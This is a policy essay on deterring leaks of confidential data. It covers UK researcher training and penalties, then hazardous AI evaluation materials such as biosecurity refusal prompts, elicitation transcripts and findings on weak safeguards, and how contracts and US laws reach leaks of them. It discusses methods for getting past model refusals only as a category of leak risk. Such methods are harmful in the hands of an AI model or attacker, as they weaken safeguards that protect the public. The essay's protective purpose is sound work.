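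Ritchie and Welpton describe how this worked at the UK Data Service's Secure Lab, which gives researchers remote access to detailed data. Its trainers told researchers that hundreds of others could lose the service if one person abused it. They also admitted that a small staff could not watch some 600 users all the time, so the users would have to watch themselves. By the trainers' account, researchers became willing to admit mistakes and occasionally even reported each other for minor infringements.

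In 2017 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's main statistics agency, commissioned Safe Researcher Training, a national course based on similar ideas. Researchers must take it before they can use ONS's secure service and several others, and more than 3,000 had done so by 2022. Trainees argue over quiz questions with several plausible answers. In another exercise they choose a team from a set of character cards, including one for a friendly, well-intentioned "loose talker" who "will break rules for a good cause".

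The course leaves out the details of data protection law. Green and colleagues believe that lecturing researchers on fines and jail implies that the trainer distrusts them, which makes them less cooperative. They also think it damages the trainer's authority, because researchers don't find the threat credible and don't see themselves as law-breakers. When the course discusses consequences, it focuses on reputation, funding, access to data and employability.

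The criminal penalties still apply to everyone who takes the course. The Digital Economy Act 2017 opens many government records to accredited researchers, and makes it an offence to disclose personal information from them if the person knows this is forbidden or is reckless about whether it is. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. An offence in the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 protects personal information held for official statistics and has the same maximum.

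The 2017 offence carries up to two years in prison, much less than Title 13's five, but it also binds anyone who received the information directly or indirectly from the researcher. It can therefore cover the unsworn co-author or the buyer whom Title 13 misses. It makes an exception for journalism in the public interest. People who took the course still face these penalties, so their good behaviour can't show that they would behave equally well without them.

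### Where the evidence about researchers' motives comes from

Jang and colleagues' statement that data users care more about personal penalties than legal ones comes from a 2017 conference paper by Green, Ritchie and two co-authors. Green and Ritchie, who both worked at UWE Bristol, were designing Safe Researcher Training at the time. The university's post *Training Researchers to Work with Confidential Data* refers readers to the same paper for the course's "evidential and conceptual basis", so the claim is not independent support for the course.

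Green and Ritchie (2023), in *Using pedagogical and psychological insights to train analysts using confidential data*, compare how the course turned out with the aims of the 2017 paper. They report no survey or experiment in which researchers weighed prison against a loss of access. They infer how researchers respond to fines and prison from a 2015 study by Kim and Kim, which they cite as demonstrating that academics' motivation comes from within. According to their reference list, that study is about elderly Koreans learning English. They also cite an international workshop that favoured appealing to researchers' own motives, but add that this view mostly reflected the participants' experience.

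The course's results don't settle the question either. About 5 percent of trainees fail the test, a rate that has hardly changed, but the test doesn't measure what people do with data afterwards. None of the organisations that provide the data services collects formal figures on compliance. The closest evidence is a review of a project team of about fifteen people whom Green and Ritchie had trained in the same way. Three years later, the team members remembered almost none of the specifics but were still promoting the attitudes they had been taught.

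Earlier slides by Welpton and Ritchie, *Incentive-compatibility in data security*, answer "Does this work?" with "YES!!". They cite an audit that found researchers monitoring themselves, and report that the number of owners supplying data rose from two to six between 2011 and 2012. The increase suggests that owners trusted the service, but it doesn't show that the service prevented leaks.

Ritchie and Welpton also wrote that fifty years of data access had produced no evidence of malicious misuse by accredited researchers. If they are right, heavy penalties may be unnecessary, but there are also almost no cases that show what deters a malicious researcher.

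Reputation is also harder to rely on in fields where researchers don't know each other. Ritchie and Welpton's example is applied labour economics, where researchers meet at small conferences and would soon learn who had caused them to lose their data. Scientists once made a similar argument against federal rules on research misconduct. According to the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), that argument relied partly on fields being close-knit, at a time when researchers were much more likely to know each other than they are now. Someone using UK Biobank's data may never meet most of the other users.

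Even so, Green and her colleagues are probably right that a remote threat of prison has little effect on ordinary users. Their explanation fits the kinds of incidents data owners usually see, and advocates of penalties have no better evidence about researchers.

### Mistakes and shortcuts

No penalty directly deters an accident, because someone who types the wrong email address isn't weighing the consequences. Fear of a penalty might lead people to take precautions, such as encrypting the file. It might also lead them to hide a mistake, so the data's owner couldn't act to limit the damage.

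The Secure Lab's trainers told researchers that mistakes were likely, and rewarded those who admitted them. A university can also penalise researchers for not reporting mistakes. The University of Surrey's *Security usage policy for SRS secure suites* (2024) bans users from the suites for six months if they fail to report a suspected breach within 24 hours, and the ban can become permanent. This gives researchers a good reason to admit a mistake, as long as the university is lenient about the mistake itself.

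Shortcuts are different, because the researcher knows about the rule and breaks it anyway. Five Safes' *What is a Safe Person?*, a guide to a widely used framework for data access, lists some typical excuses. A researcher who lets an unauthorised colleague see the data says, "They are working with me; I trust them." Another says they can't finish a paper without taking the data to a conference. Such researchers don't see themselves as a risk, so a warning about prison seems to them to be meant for someone else.

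Ritchie and Welpton believe that deliberate misuse of secure facilities almost always starts with frustration at working practices that researchers don't understand. If so, explaining a rule, or dropping one that serves no purpose, may prevent more misuse than any penalty. Loss of access is still a plausible deterrent to shortcuts such as sharing a login, since sharing is fairly easy to prove and the login's owner will usually want to keep their access.

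### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades, though mostly for much more ordinary crimes. In a 2013 review, Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University found far more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Lengthening an already long sentence seems to deter very little. David Lee and Justin McCrary, for example, studied young offenders in Florida, where courts punish people much more severely from the age of 18, and found that offending barely fell when they turned 18.

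A tenured economist has more to lose than most teenage offenders, and might dread even a month in prison. But the research suggests that Congress would achieve more by paying for inspections than by raising Title 13's maximum sentence from five years to ten.

A leaker whom nobody detects suffers neither a ban nor prison, so we can't conclude that a ban is always better. But an owner can impose a ban without going to court. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* warns researchers that using the service incorrectly may lead to suspension and further sanctions, and that ONS monitors it continuously. Under its research access policy, ONS can impose a penalty when an investigation concludes that this would help protect the data.

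Ritchie and Welpton draw on a different part of criminology, the study of legitimacy. People who think the police enforce fair laws fairly are more likely to obey the law, whatever their chance of getting caught. This is a good reason to explain the rules to researchers and apply them consistently. But it doesn't justify abolishing the penalties, since researchers may well think it fair to punish someone who sells patients' records.

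### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a data owner traces one leak in ten to the person responsible. Of the leakers it traces, 90% lose access and 1% go to prison for five years. A career researcher regards five years in prison as equivalent to losing $2 million, and values continued access and the reputation that goes with it at $200,000. A one-time leaker fears prison just as much but values future access at only $5,000.

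| Invented figures | Career researcher | One-time leaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner traces the leak | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of losing access once traced | 90% | 90% |
| Value of future access | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of losing access | $18,000 | $450 |
| Chance of prison once traced | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of five years in prison | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost of prison | $2,000 | $2,000 |
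| Total expected cost | $20,000 | $2,450 |

The expected harm of each penalty is the chance that a leaker is traced, times the chance that a traced leaker receives the penalty, times the harm it would do to them. For the career researcher, the expected harm of losing access is nine times that of prison. The two would be equal only if 9 percent of traced leakers went to prison.

Doubling the sentence to ten years would add only $2,000 to the career researcher's total, even if ten years seemed twice as bad as five. Doubling the chance of tracing the leak would add $20,000, because it makes both penalties more likely.

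Ritchie and Welpton stress that real people don't calculate like this. They may greatly overestimate the chance of prison and fear it more than the table implies, or feel sure of escaping detection and fear neither penalty. The example also leaves out that a criminal investigation could ruin a career even if it ends without a conviction.

### Someone who only needs to leak once

Ritchie and Welpton acknowledge that researchers would have different incentives if research were a "one-shot" game. It is one for a contractor who is about to leave, or a doctoral student who has decided to give up research. In the table, prison counts for more than four times as much as a ban for such a person, but the total is still only $2,450. A buyer's offer of $50,000 would easily outweigh both penalties.

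At the current detection rate, courts would have to imprison about a quarter of traced leakers to make that sale not worth the risk. If the owner could trace half of all leaks, imprisoning one traced leaker in twenty would be enough. A criminal penalty therefore deters a one-time leaker more than a ban does, but only if people expect prosecutors to use it.

A career researcher could also leak data once if offered enough money. And after an owner permanently bans someone who still has a copy of the data, it can no longer use the threat of a ban to deter that person from leaking it.

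The British work on cooperation barely covers this kind of leaker. Ritchie and Welpton were writing about research with government data, and they note that other data, such as a shop's loyalty card records, may have significant commercial value.

Someone who leaks for a cause may not want money. According to prosecutors, the tax contractor Charles Littlejohn sought his job hoping to get Donald Trump's returns, and a possible five-year sentence didn't stop him. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Should Make the IRS Treat Taxpayer Privacy as Mandatory* calls the prison term he received "a rare sanction in disclosure cases", so he may have thought prison was unlikely. His sentence could make the next contractor more cautious. But someone convinced that the public must see a file may accept even a likely prison term. In that case, the owner's best protection is to limit who can open the file and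 what they can take away.

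## How are hazardous AI evaluation materials guarded now, and how far could contracts go?

Evaluators and AI developers protect hazardous evaluation materials mainly by choosing who may see them, and they use contracts to hold those people to conditions. Tougher contracts could do a lot to deter evaluators who want to keep working in the field. They would do much less to deter someone with no money who is leaving the field, and almost nothing to deter a stranger who obtains a copy.

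### What could leak, and from whom

Four kinds of material matter most:

- Question sets, sometimes with answers. Evaluators put these to a model to measure what it knows or whether it refuses. The questions alone can show a reader what to look for, and an answer key may explain it.
- Transcripts of successful elicitation, in which a tester got dangerous help out of a model. These contain both the help and the wording that produced it.
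- Test methods, including ways to get past a model's refusals.
- Findings about weak safeguards, such as a subject on which most models answer when they should refuse.

Developers hold hazardous evaluation materials from their own testing, as do outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that some evaluators can retrain a model on their own examples and examine its safety filters. These evaluators learn what harm the model could help with, how to get around its safeguards and where the filters fail. Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely. The legal safeguards they list are non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the test.

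### How SecureBio guards its BioTIER prompts

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, built BioTIER to measure whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions and still answer harmless ones. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but notable potential for misuse, and 144 are harmless.

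SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a request process open to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. SecureBio also withholds some prompts. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on the withheld ones, its developer may have trained it on a copy. This comparison could reveal a leak into training data, but it could not detect someone who only read the file.

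Ordinary testing can also disclose the prompts to AI developers. SecureBio ran them on 52 models from ten developers, and a tester who uses a developer's online service has to send the prompts to that company.

One BioTIER finding shows that a hazardous item can be as small as the name of a prompt theme. Among the four models that refused most reliably, a single theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues published these figures but withheld the theme's name. With it, a malicious reader would have known where nearly all the models' safeguards were weakest.

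They also found that one model with few safeguards gave a substantive response to 95 percent of the dangerous prompts, though they did not check whether the responses were accurate. Someone who stole only the questions might therefore get answers to most of them from such a model. But anyone can already ask such a model their own questions, so keeping the questions secret mainly stops people from learning what to ask.

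Other groups differ in what they make public and what they restrict. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a test of whether models will help design toxins, has public code, but its developers review each request for the prompts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) makes two of its 107 evaluations public. *BioDisclose* (2026) relies more on editing, replacing restricted names, quantities and procedures with placeholders in its public version.

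The US government is also acquiring question sets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a federal testing centre under a research and development agreement. Scale keeps the questions private, partly so that models can't learn them in advance.

All these arrangements resemble ICPSR's application process more than its remote enclave. They screen applicants, but an approved user who receives a copy can pass it on.

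### The RUSI taskforce

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a framework for giving outside evaluators secure access to advanced AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual specialists. In all, 39 experts took part. Google supported the project. The framework covers only closed models, which the public can't download, and leaves out testing by government regulators.

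The recommended controls assume that a contract or a memorandum of understanding sets the terms of access. A memorandum often isn't legally binding, so an evaluator who broke one might owe no damages.

The taskforce rated how much each type of access contributes to each of several risks. "High" means an attack or accident would be significantly harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The taskforce gave these ratings for evaluation data and results.

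| Risk | Rating | The concern |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods get out by mistake |
| Reconstruction of the model's capabilities | Medium | Results show what the model can do and how it is developing |
| Bypassing safeguards | Medium | Results show known weaknesses and defences |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Somebody obtains logins to the testing systems |
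| Manipulation of the model | Low | Results help an attacker who wants to alter the model |
| Weaponisation | Low | Descriptions of threats help an attacker choose targets |
| Model theft; access that outlasts its purpose | Not applicable | |

The low rating for weaponisation could mislead. Hurel and colleagues define weaponisation as using a model's capabilities to do real-world harm, so the rating reflects how much evaluation data would help an attack that uses the model. But a detailed answer key could also help an attacker who doesn't use the model. The taskforce focused mostly on protecting the developer's property and systems, and it calls its ratings "merely indicative".

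Its contractual controls include:

- destroying data after the test and ending access on a set date;
- reporting security incidents, and telling the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours;
- passing a security assessment before receiving access;
- protecting researchers who act in good faith from liability.

These duties are sensible, and most have a counterpart in ICPSR's agreement. The list covers consequences in much less detail. It includes procedures for terminating access, but no sum that an evaluator would owe after a leak.

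### What to leave out of a public report

An evaluator that publishes nothing gives the public no reason to believe its results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests meant to address this. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria, such as how many questions a test has, who graded the answers and how well human experts did.

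One criterion asks for a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. The criteria's own mock example hides the pathogen's name and about 600 words of laboratory procedure, but a reader can still see how difficult the question is.

The advice is for developers to leave details that are too hazardous to publish out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body about what it saw. A developer that does this loses no marks for the omission.

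This is a good way to address the suspicion that a company is hiding bad results behind a claim of danger. But it does not punish leaks, and it gives the most sensitive details to one more organisation, whose staff need their own rules.

### Who decides on redactions

For its first Frontier Risk Report, the non-profit evaluator METR tested internal models and saw non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact any non-public information about itself and could withdraw from the project at any time. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, but did not seek their approval. It says they had no editorial control beyond the redactions.

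The split makes sense for trade secrets, but it isn't designed for hazardous findings. A company could remove a finding because it was dangerous or embarrassing. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR has at other times commented on whether a company's redactions were justified, as it did for an Anthropic report on sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different Anthropic report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR explains that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

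The US government's arrangements are harder to examine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes, so transcripts of the tests could be unusually dangerous. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests will take place in classified environments, which means secrecy laws may apply as well as contracts.

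The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If readers doubted the centre's independence, they would have less trust in a statement from it that a developer's redactions were justified.

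The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

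In Britain, the AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lawyers can't negotiate elaborate penalties in that time, so any tough terms would have to be in a standard agreement that both sides had already signed.

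### How these materials differ from personal data

A data use agreement written for health records would fit hazardous evaluation materials badly, for several reasons.

A single leak of a dangerous method can be irreversible, because one capable reader could use it to harm people anywhere, even years later. A leaked medical file can't be recalled either, but the damage falls mostly on the people in it, and the data owner can warn them. Leaks of findings about weak safeguards are less permanent, because a developer can fix the safeguards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 percent of the dangerous prompts when SecureBio retested it in July 2026, up from 45.5 percent in its first test, so a leaked list of its earlier weaknesses would have been partly out of date. But developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

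Patients whose data are used in research can complain, withdraw from a study or sue. The future victims of an attack that uses leaked evaluation materials are not parties to the contract and don't know they will be victims, so nobody outside the contract has a reason to check whether an evaluator is keeping its promises.

The holder may also lose little money from a leak. A company whose trade secrets leak can point to lost sales, but SecureBio, which paid for BioTIER with support from charitable funders and several AI firms, would struggle to show lost income if the prompts appeared online. Harm to other people would mostly not count in a contract claim.

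Finally, the most dangerous item, unlike a set of 500,000 health records, may be short enough to memorise. An evaluator can leave a secure room remembering the name of a weak theme.

### How strong could a contract be?

Developers, evaluators and funders could strengthen these contracts in at least six ways, most of which already exist in some form for restricted research data or in ordinary commerce.

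**Individual signatures.** An organisation usually signs for its staff, so an employee who leaks the materials may not have signed anything personally. Everyone who opens the materials could sign a personal promise that lasts after they change jobs, as NCES requires with its affidavits. The owner could then sue the leaker, though the leaker might not be able to pay.

**Agreed damages.** Courts refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the likely loss, so the owner needs a loss it can measure, probably the cost of replacing a spoiled test. If each of BioTIER's 542 prompts took ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour (both invented figures), a new set would cost about $813,000. A court might well accept that sum as damages for leaking the whole file. It would be much harder to justify for one leaked transcript, even if the transcript were more dangerous than the entire question set. A government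 institute that was a party to the contract could perhaps add its own costs of responding to a leak.

The evaluator could post a bond by depositing money in advance and forfeiting it after a proven leak, so no one would have to collect from an evaluator who can't pay. A court would probably still ask whether the amount was a penalty. A large bond would also shut out small non-profits and university groups, leaving developers with fewer independent critics. A surety company could provide the bond for a fee, and would then have a reason to inspect the evaluator's security.

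**Shared exclusion.** Developers and evaluators could agree that anyone who deliberately leaks hazardous materials loses access everywhere. This would probably be the strongest deterrent for career evaluators, because the field is small and a few companies control access to the leading models. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a developer could accuse an evaluator of a leak after an unwelcome report. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone also risk an antitrust claim. An independent panel should decide whether a leak took place, and the agreement should protect good-faith criticism.

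**Marked copies.** As with data files, the owner could hide a different fingerprint in each recipient's question set by slightly changing the wording or adding a few unique decoy questions. If a model's outputs matched one version unusually closely, that might suggest whose copy its developer had used. But two recipients who compared copies could spot the marks, and paraphrasing the questions would remove many of them. Changing the wording can also affect a model's score, so decoys are probably less likely to distort the results.

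**Funding conditions.** A foundation could require every evaluator it supports to adopt these terms, and stop funding any that covered up a leak. It wouldn't have to go to court, and a standard contract could spread quickly this way. This would have little effect on large AI companies, which don't depend on grants.

The measures work best together. In the earlier invented example, a possible ban had an expected cost of $18,000 for a career researcher if the owner traced one leak in ten. If marked copies raised the chance of tracing a leak to one in two, the expected cost would rise to $90,000, more than the buyer's offer of $50,000 even without a criminal penalty.

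For the one-time leaker in that example, a ban would have an expected cost of only $2,250, even with better tracing. To outweigh the same offer, the owner would have to collect about $95,500 from every leaker it traced, or about $495,500 without marked copies. Few junior evaluators could post a personal bond of either size.

### What even a strong contract would miss

A contract is useful only if somebody enforces it, and the injured party may not want to sue. A developer that sued over a leaked transcript would draw attention to its model's output and might have to discuss the contents in court. An evaluator whose questions leaked from a developer would have to sue a company whose cooperation it needs. The agreement could name a government institute as a third-party beneficiary with its own right to sue, as ICPSR does for its funder. That would help if the institute had the staff and independence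 to sue.

A contract does not bind thieves or people who receive the materials later. If a hacker steals an evaluator's password, the evaluator may owe damages for poor security, but the hacker is not liable under the contract.

Someone who leaks out of conviction may accept losing a career and forfeiting a bond. An evaluator might believe that a developer is about to release a dangerous model and is hiding the results. The taskforce's controls require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer, which wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts the developer. A right to report the findings confidentially to a government institute would give that person an alternative to publishing them.

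Contracts also offer little protection against compelled disclosure. The suit over the White House framework shows that people already use public records law to seek documents about AI testing. A federal institute can't avoid that law by promising a developer secrecy, and many state universities face similar state laws. Legislation, not the contract, determines whether hazardous test materials would be exempt.

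## Which existing laws already reach a leak of hazardous evaluation materials?

Congress has never passed a law specifically for hazardous evaluation materials, but several older laws would apply to some leaks. Which laws apply depends mainly on who owns the materials, whether they concern nuclear weapons, and what the leaker intended. A privately owned set of biology questions has the least protection, no matter how dangerous its contents are.

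Suppose a contractor for a non-profit evaluator has permission to open its set of hazardous biology questions and answers. The evaluator's own experts wrote the set, and no government agency funded or classified it. The contractor posts it on an open website for free because they think the public should see it. That breaks the contract, but it probably isn't a federal crime.

### The contractor's own login

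The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the act, because he had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The act therefore covers someone who gets into files or folders that are off limits to them, but not someone who, like the contractor, misuses a file they are allowed to open.

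If the contractor had borrowed a colleague's login to reach a closed folder, the act would probably apply. An evaluator can therefore make the act more useful by giving each person access only to the files they need. The maximum sentence for a first offence of unauthorized access like this is usually one year in prison, or five if the offender acted for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.

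A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise section 1030 cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't change the result in *Van Buren*. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can do that.

### The question set as a trade secret

Trade secret law gives the evaluator its best claim. Information is a trade secret under federal law if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. How dangerous the information is doesn't matter. A question set that took experts thousands of hours to write, and that AI developers would like to see before a test, probably qualifies, but a single transcript might not.

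The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who discloses it in breach of a duty of secrecy. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice the ordinary damages on top of them. Using the invented figure of $813,000 for replacing the BioTIER prompts, the total could reach about $2.4 million. A court could enforce that sum, unlike a contractual penalty, because Congress has authorised it. But a contractor who leaked the prompts to inform the public may not have acted maliciously, and may be unable to pay.

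In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also order officers to seize the material without warning the defendant. That could stop a leak if the contractor has threatened to publish and still holds the only stolen copy.

The criminal offence, section 1832 of Title 18, carries up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Posting a file for free fits these requirements poorly, but selling it would fit well, as would giving it to an AI developer that wanted its model to score higher on the test. If the defendant knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, section 1831 applies instead. It carries up to 15 years, and the benefit doesn't have to be economic.

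### If the contractor wants an attack

Section 842(p) of Title 18 bans sharing information about making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, but only in two cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. In the first, a person distributes the information and intends that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. In the second, the person gives it to a particular recipient, knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012) defines these weapons to include those that involve a biological agent or toxin. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

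This is the only criminal law on the list that clearly covers the biology set regardless of who owns it. It applies to "any person", and the information doesn't have to be secret. The contractor would commit the first offence by posting the answers with a message urging readers to carry out an attack. A message urging regulators to act would not be enough, even if the contractor realised that an unknown reader might misuse the file.

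Intent is hard to prove when a speaker doesn't announce it. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* comes from the prosecution of Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist accused of demonstrating how to make an incendiary device at a talk in San Diego, a day after a large arson fire there. The court let the case go ahead, but the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. Coronado later pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison. An evaluator's contractor with no history of violence would be much harder to convict.

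### If the questions are about nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, a category that includes data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Data fall into the category because of their subject, wherever they came from and whether or not an official has marked the document, and they stay in it until the government removes them. A model's transcript could in theory contain Restricted Data even if nobody involved in the test had a security clearance, though a question set drawn from declassified textbooks would not.

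The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone with access to the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", whether or not they have sworn an oath. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Without that intent, the maximum is ten years, and the prosecutor must show that the person had reason to believe the data would be used to do either. A contractor who posted a weapon design where any foreign government could read it would struggle to deny having had reason to believe this.

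The act also has a lesser offence, which prosecutors can prove without showing how anyone will use the data. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, it applies to current and former federal employees, federal contractors and their employees, and licensees of the nuclear regulator. They break the law if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is not authorised to receive them. If the evaluator had a federal contract, its own contractor might be covered too. But the offence carries no prison term, and its maximum fine is $12,500. If the government traced one leak in ten, the expected fine would be at most $1,250. The general law on fines could raise the maximum only if the leaker made money or caused a loss that a court could measure.

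Under the U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations*, any person or organisation with an Energy Department contract or agreement can also owe a civil penalty if they or their employees break the department's rules on protecting Restricted Data or other sensitive information.

### How developers test for nuclear knowledge

Much nuclear knowledge is secret by law, so developers need the government's help to test whether their models reveal it. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

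Anthropic and NNSA then built a classifier, an AI system that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic says NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it with the company. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless queries.

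This arrangement limits what a leaker at the company could reveal, because the government kept the most sensitive knowledge. A biology evaluator has no equivalent agency to hold its answer key and usually has to write the hazardous answers itself.

The same secrecy can make a private test less useful. OpenAI tested its o1 model for nuclear knowledge without classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that this limited how well it could assess some steps in making a weapon. Cooperation with NNSA can also end for unrelated reasons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and that the Energy Department was reviewing its contracts with the company. The criminal duties would outlast any such contract because they also bind former contractors.

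### If the government owns the questions

Changing the owner from a non-profit to a federal agency brings in three more laws.

Section 641 of Title 18 punishes people who steal government property, or who sell or hand it over without authority. The maximum is ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. A stolen hard drive plainly counts as property, but appeals courts disagree about whether information alone does. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates did not count. A contractor who copied an agency's question set and left the original in place could argue that the questions were not property either.

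Ownership can also be unclear. The statute covers property made under a contract for the United States, but a prosecutor would have to determine whether the joint research agreement behind Scale's DualChem questions gave the government ownership of anything.

Section 1905 of Title 18 is a narrower law on federal employees' disclosure of trade secrets and other confidential business information they learn in their jobs. It could apply to an official who leaked a developer's test results. The text doesn't specify any required knowledge or intent, but an appeals court has required proof that the official knew the information was confidential. A convicted official must lose the job and faces up to one year in prison, compared with five under Title 13. Section 1905 doesn't cover most outside contractors.

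Classified materials have much stronger protection. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. They can't classify a non-profit's questions just because the questions are dangerous. Running private questions in one of the Commerce Department's classified test environments also doesn't by itself make the copy the owner keeps classified.

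More test materials will probably become classified. The White House order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers' employees who receive these assessments will have the same duties as anyone else who holds classified information.

The main offence for leaking such materials is section 793 of Title 18, part of the Espionage Act. Anyone who wilfully passes "information relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. If they leak information rather than a document, they must also have had reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 793 also punishes gross negligence by someone entrusted with the material, so it can cover some accidents that Title 13 and CIPSEA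 do not.

Section 793 doesn't require that the information be classified, so a prosecutor could try to use it for a leak of a private biology evaluation set. But courts have generally limited it to information that the government itself closely holds. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned an espionage conviction over reports on American aviation that the defendant had compiled from lawful, openly available sources. Although an evaluator's answer key isn't openly available, the government hasn't tried to keep it secret.

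### Why a private email may be worse than a public post

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's control list includes some pathogens and toxins, so an evaluation answer that explained how to produce one could count as controlled technology. Showing that answer to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export.

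Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the violation isn't wilful, the department can impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial. That penalty is $300,000, before any adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A contractor who sold the biology answers to a foreign buyer might face a heavy penalty. The separate rule on bulk personal data would not apply, since the set contains no personal records.

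Posting the answers publicly may take them outside export controls. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Published* exempts unclassified technology once it is available to the public without restrictions, and lists posting it on an open website as one way to make it available. The exemption doesn't expressly require the owner's consent. A prosecutor could argue that the upload was an illegal export because it happened a moment before the file became public, but the text would better support the contractor's reading.

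The department has already closed this exemption for computer files that an automated machine can use directly to make a firearm. Those files stay controlled even after someone posts them online. The department could try to write a similar exception for biological answer keys, although free-speech law would limit what it could ban.

A second exemption covers technology that arises from fundamental research and "is intended to be published", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). An evaluator who always meant to keep the answers secret can't easily rely on this. Export controls may therefore apply to the answers while the evaluator guards them but stop applying once somebody leaks them.

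### The June 2026 action against two Anthropic models

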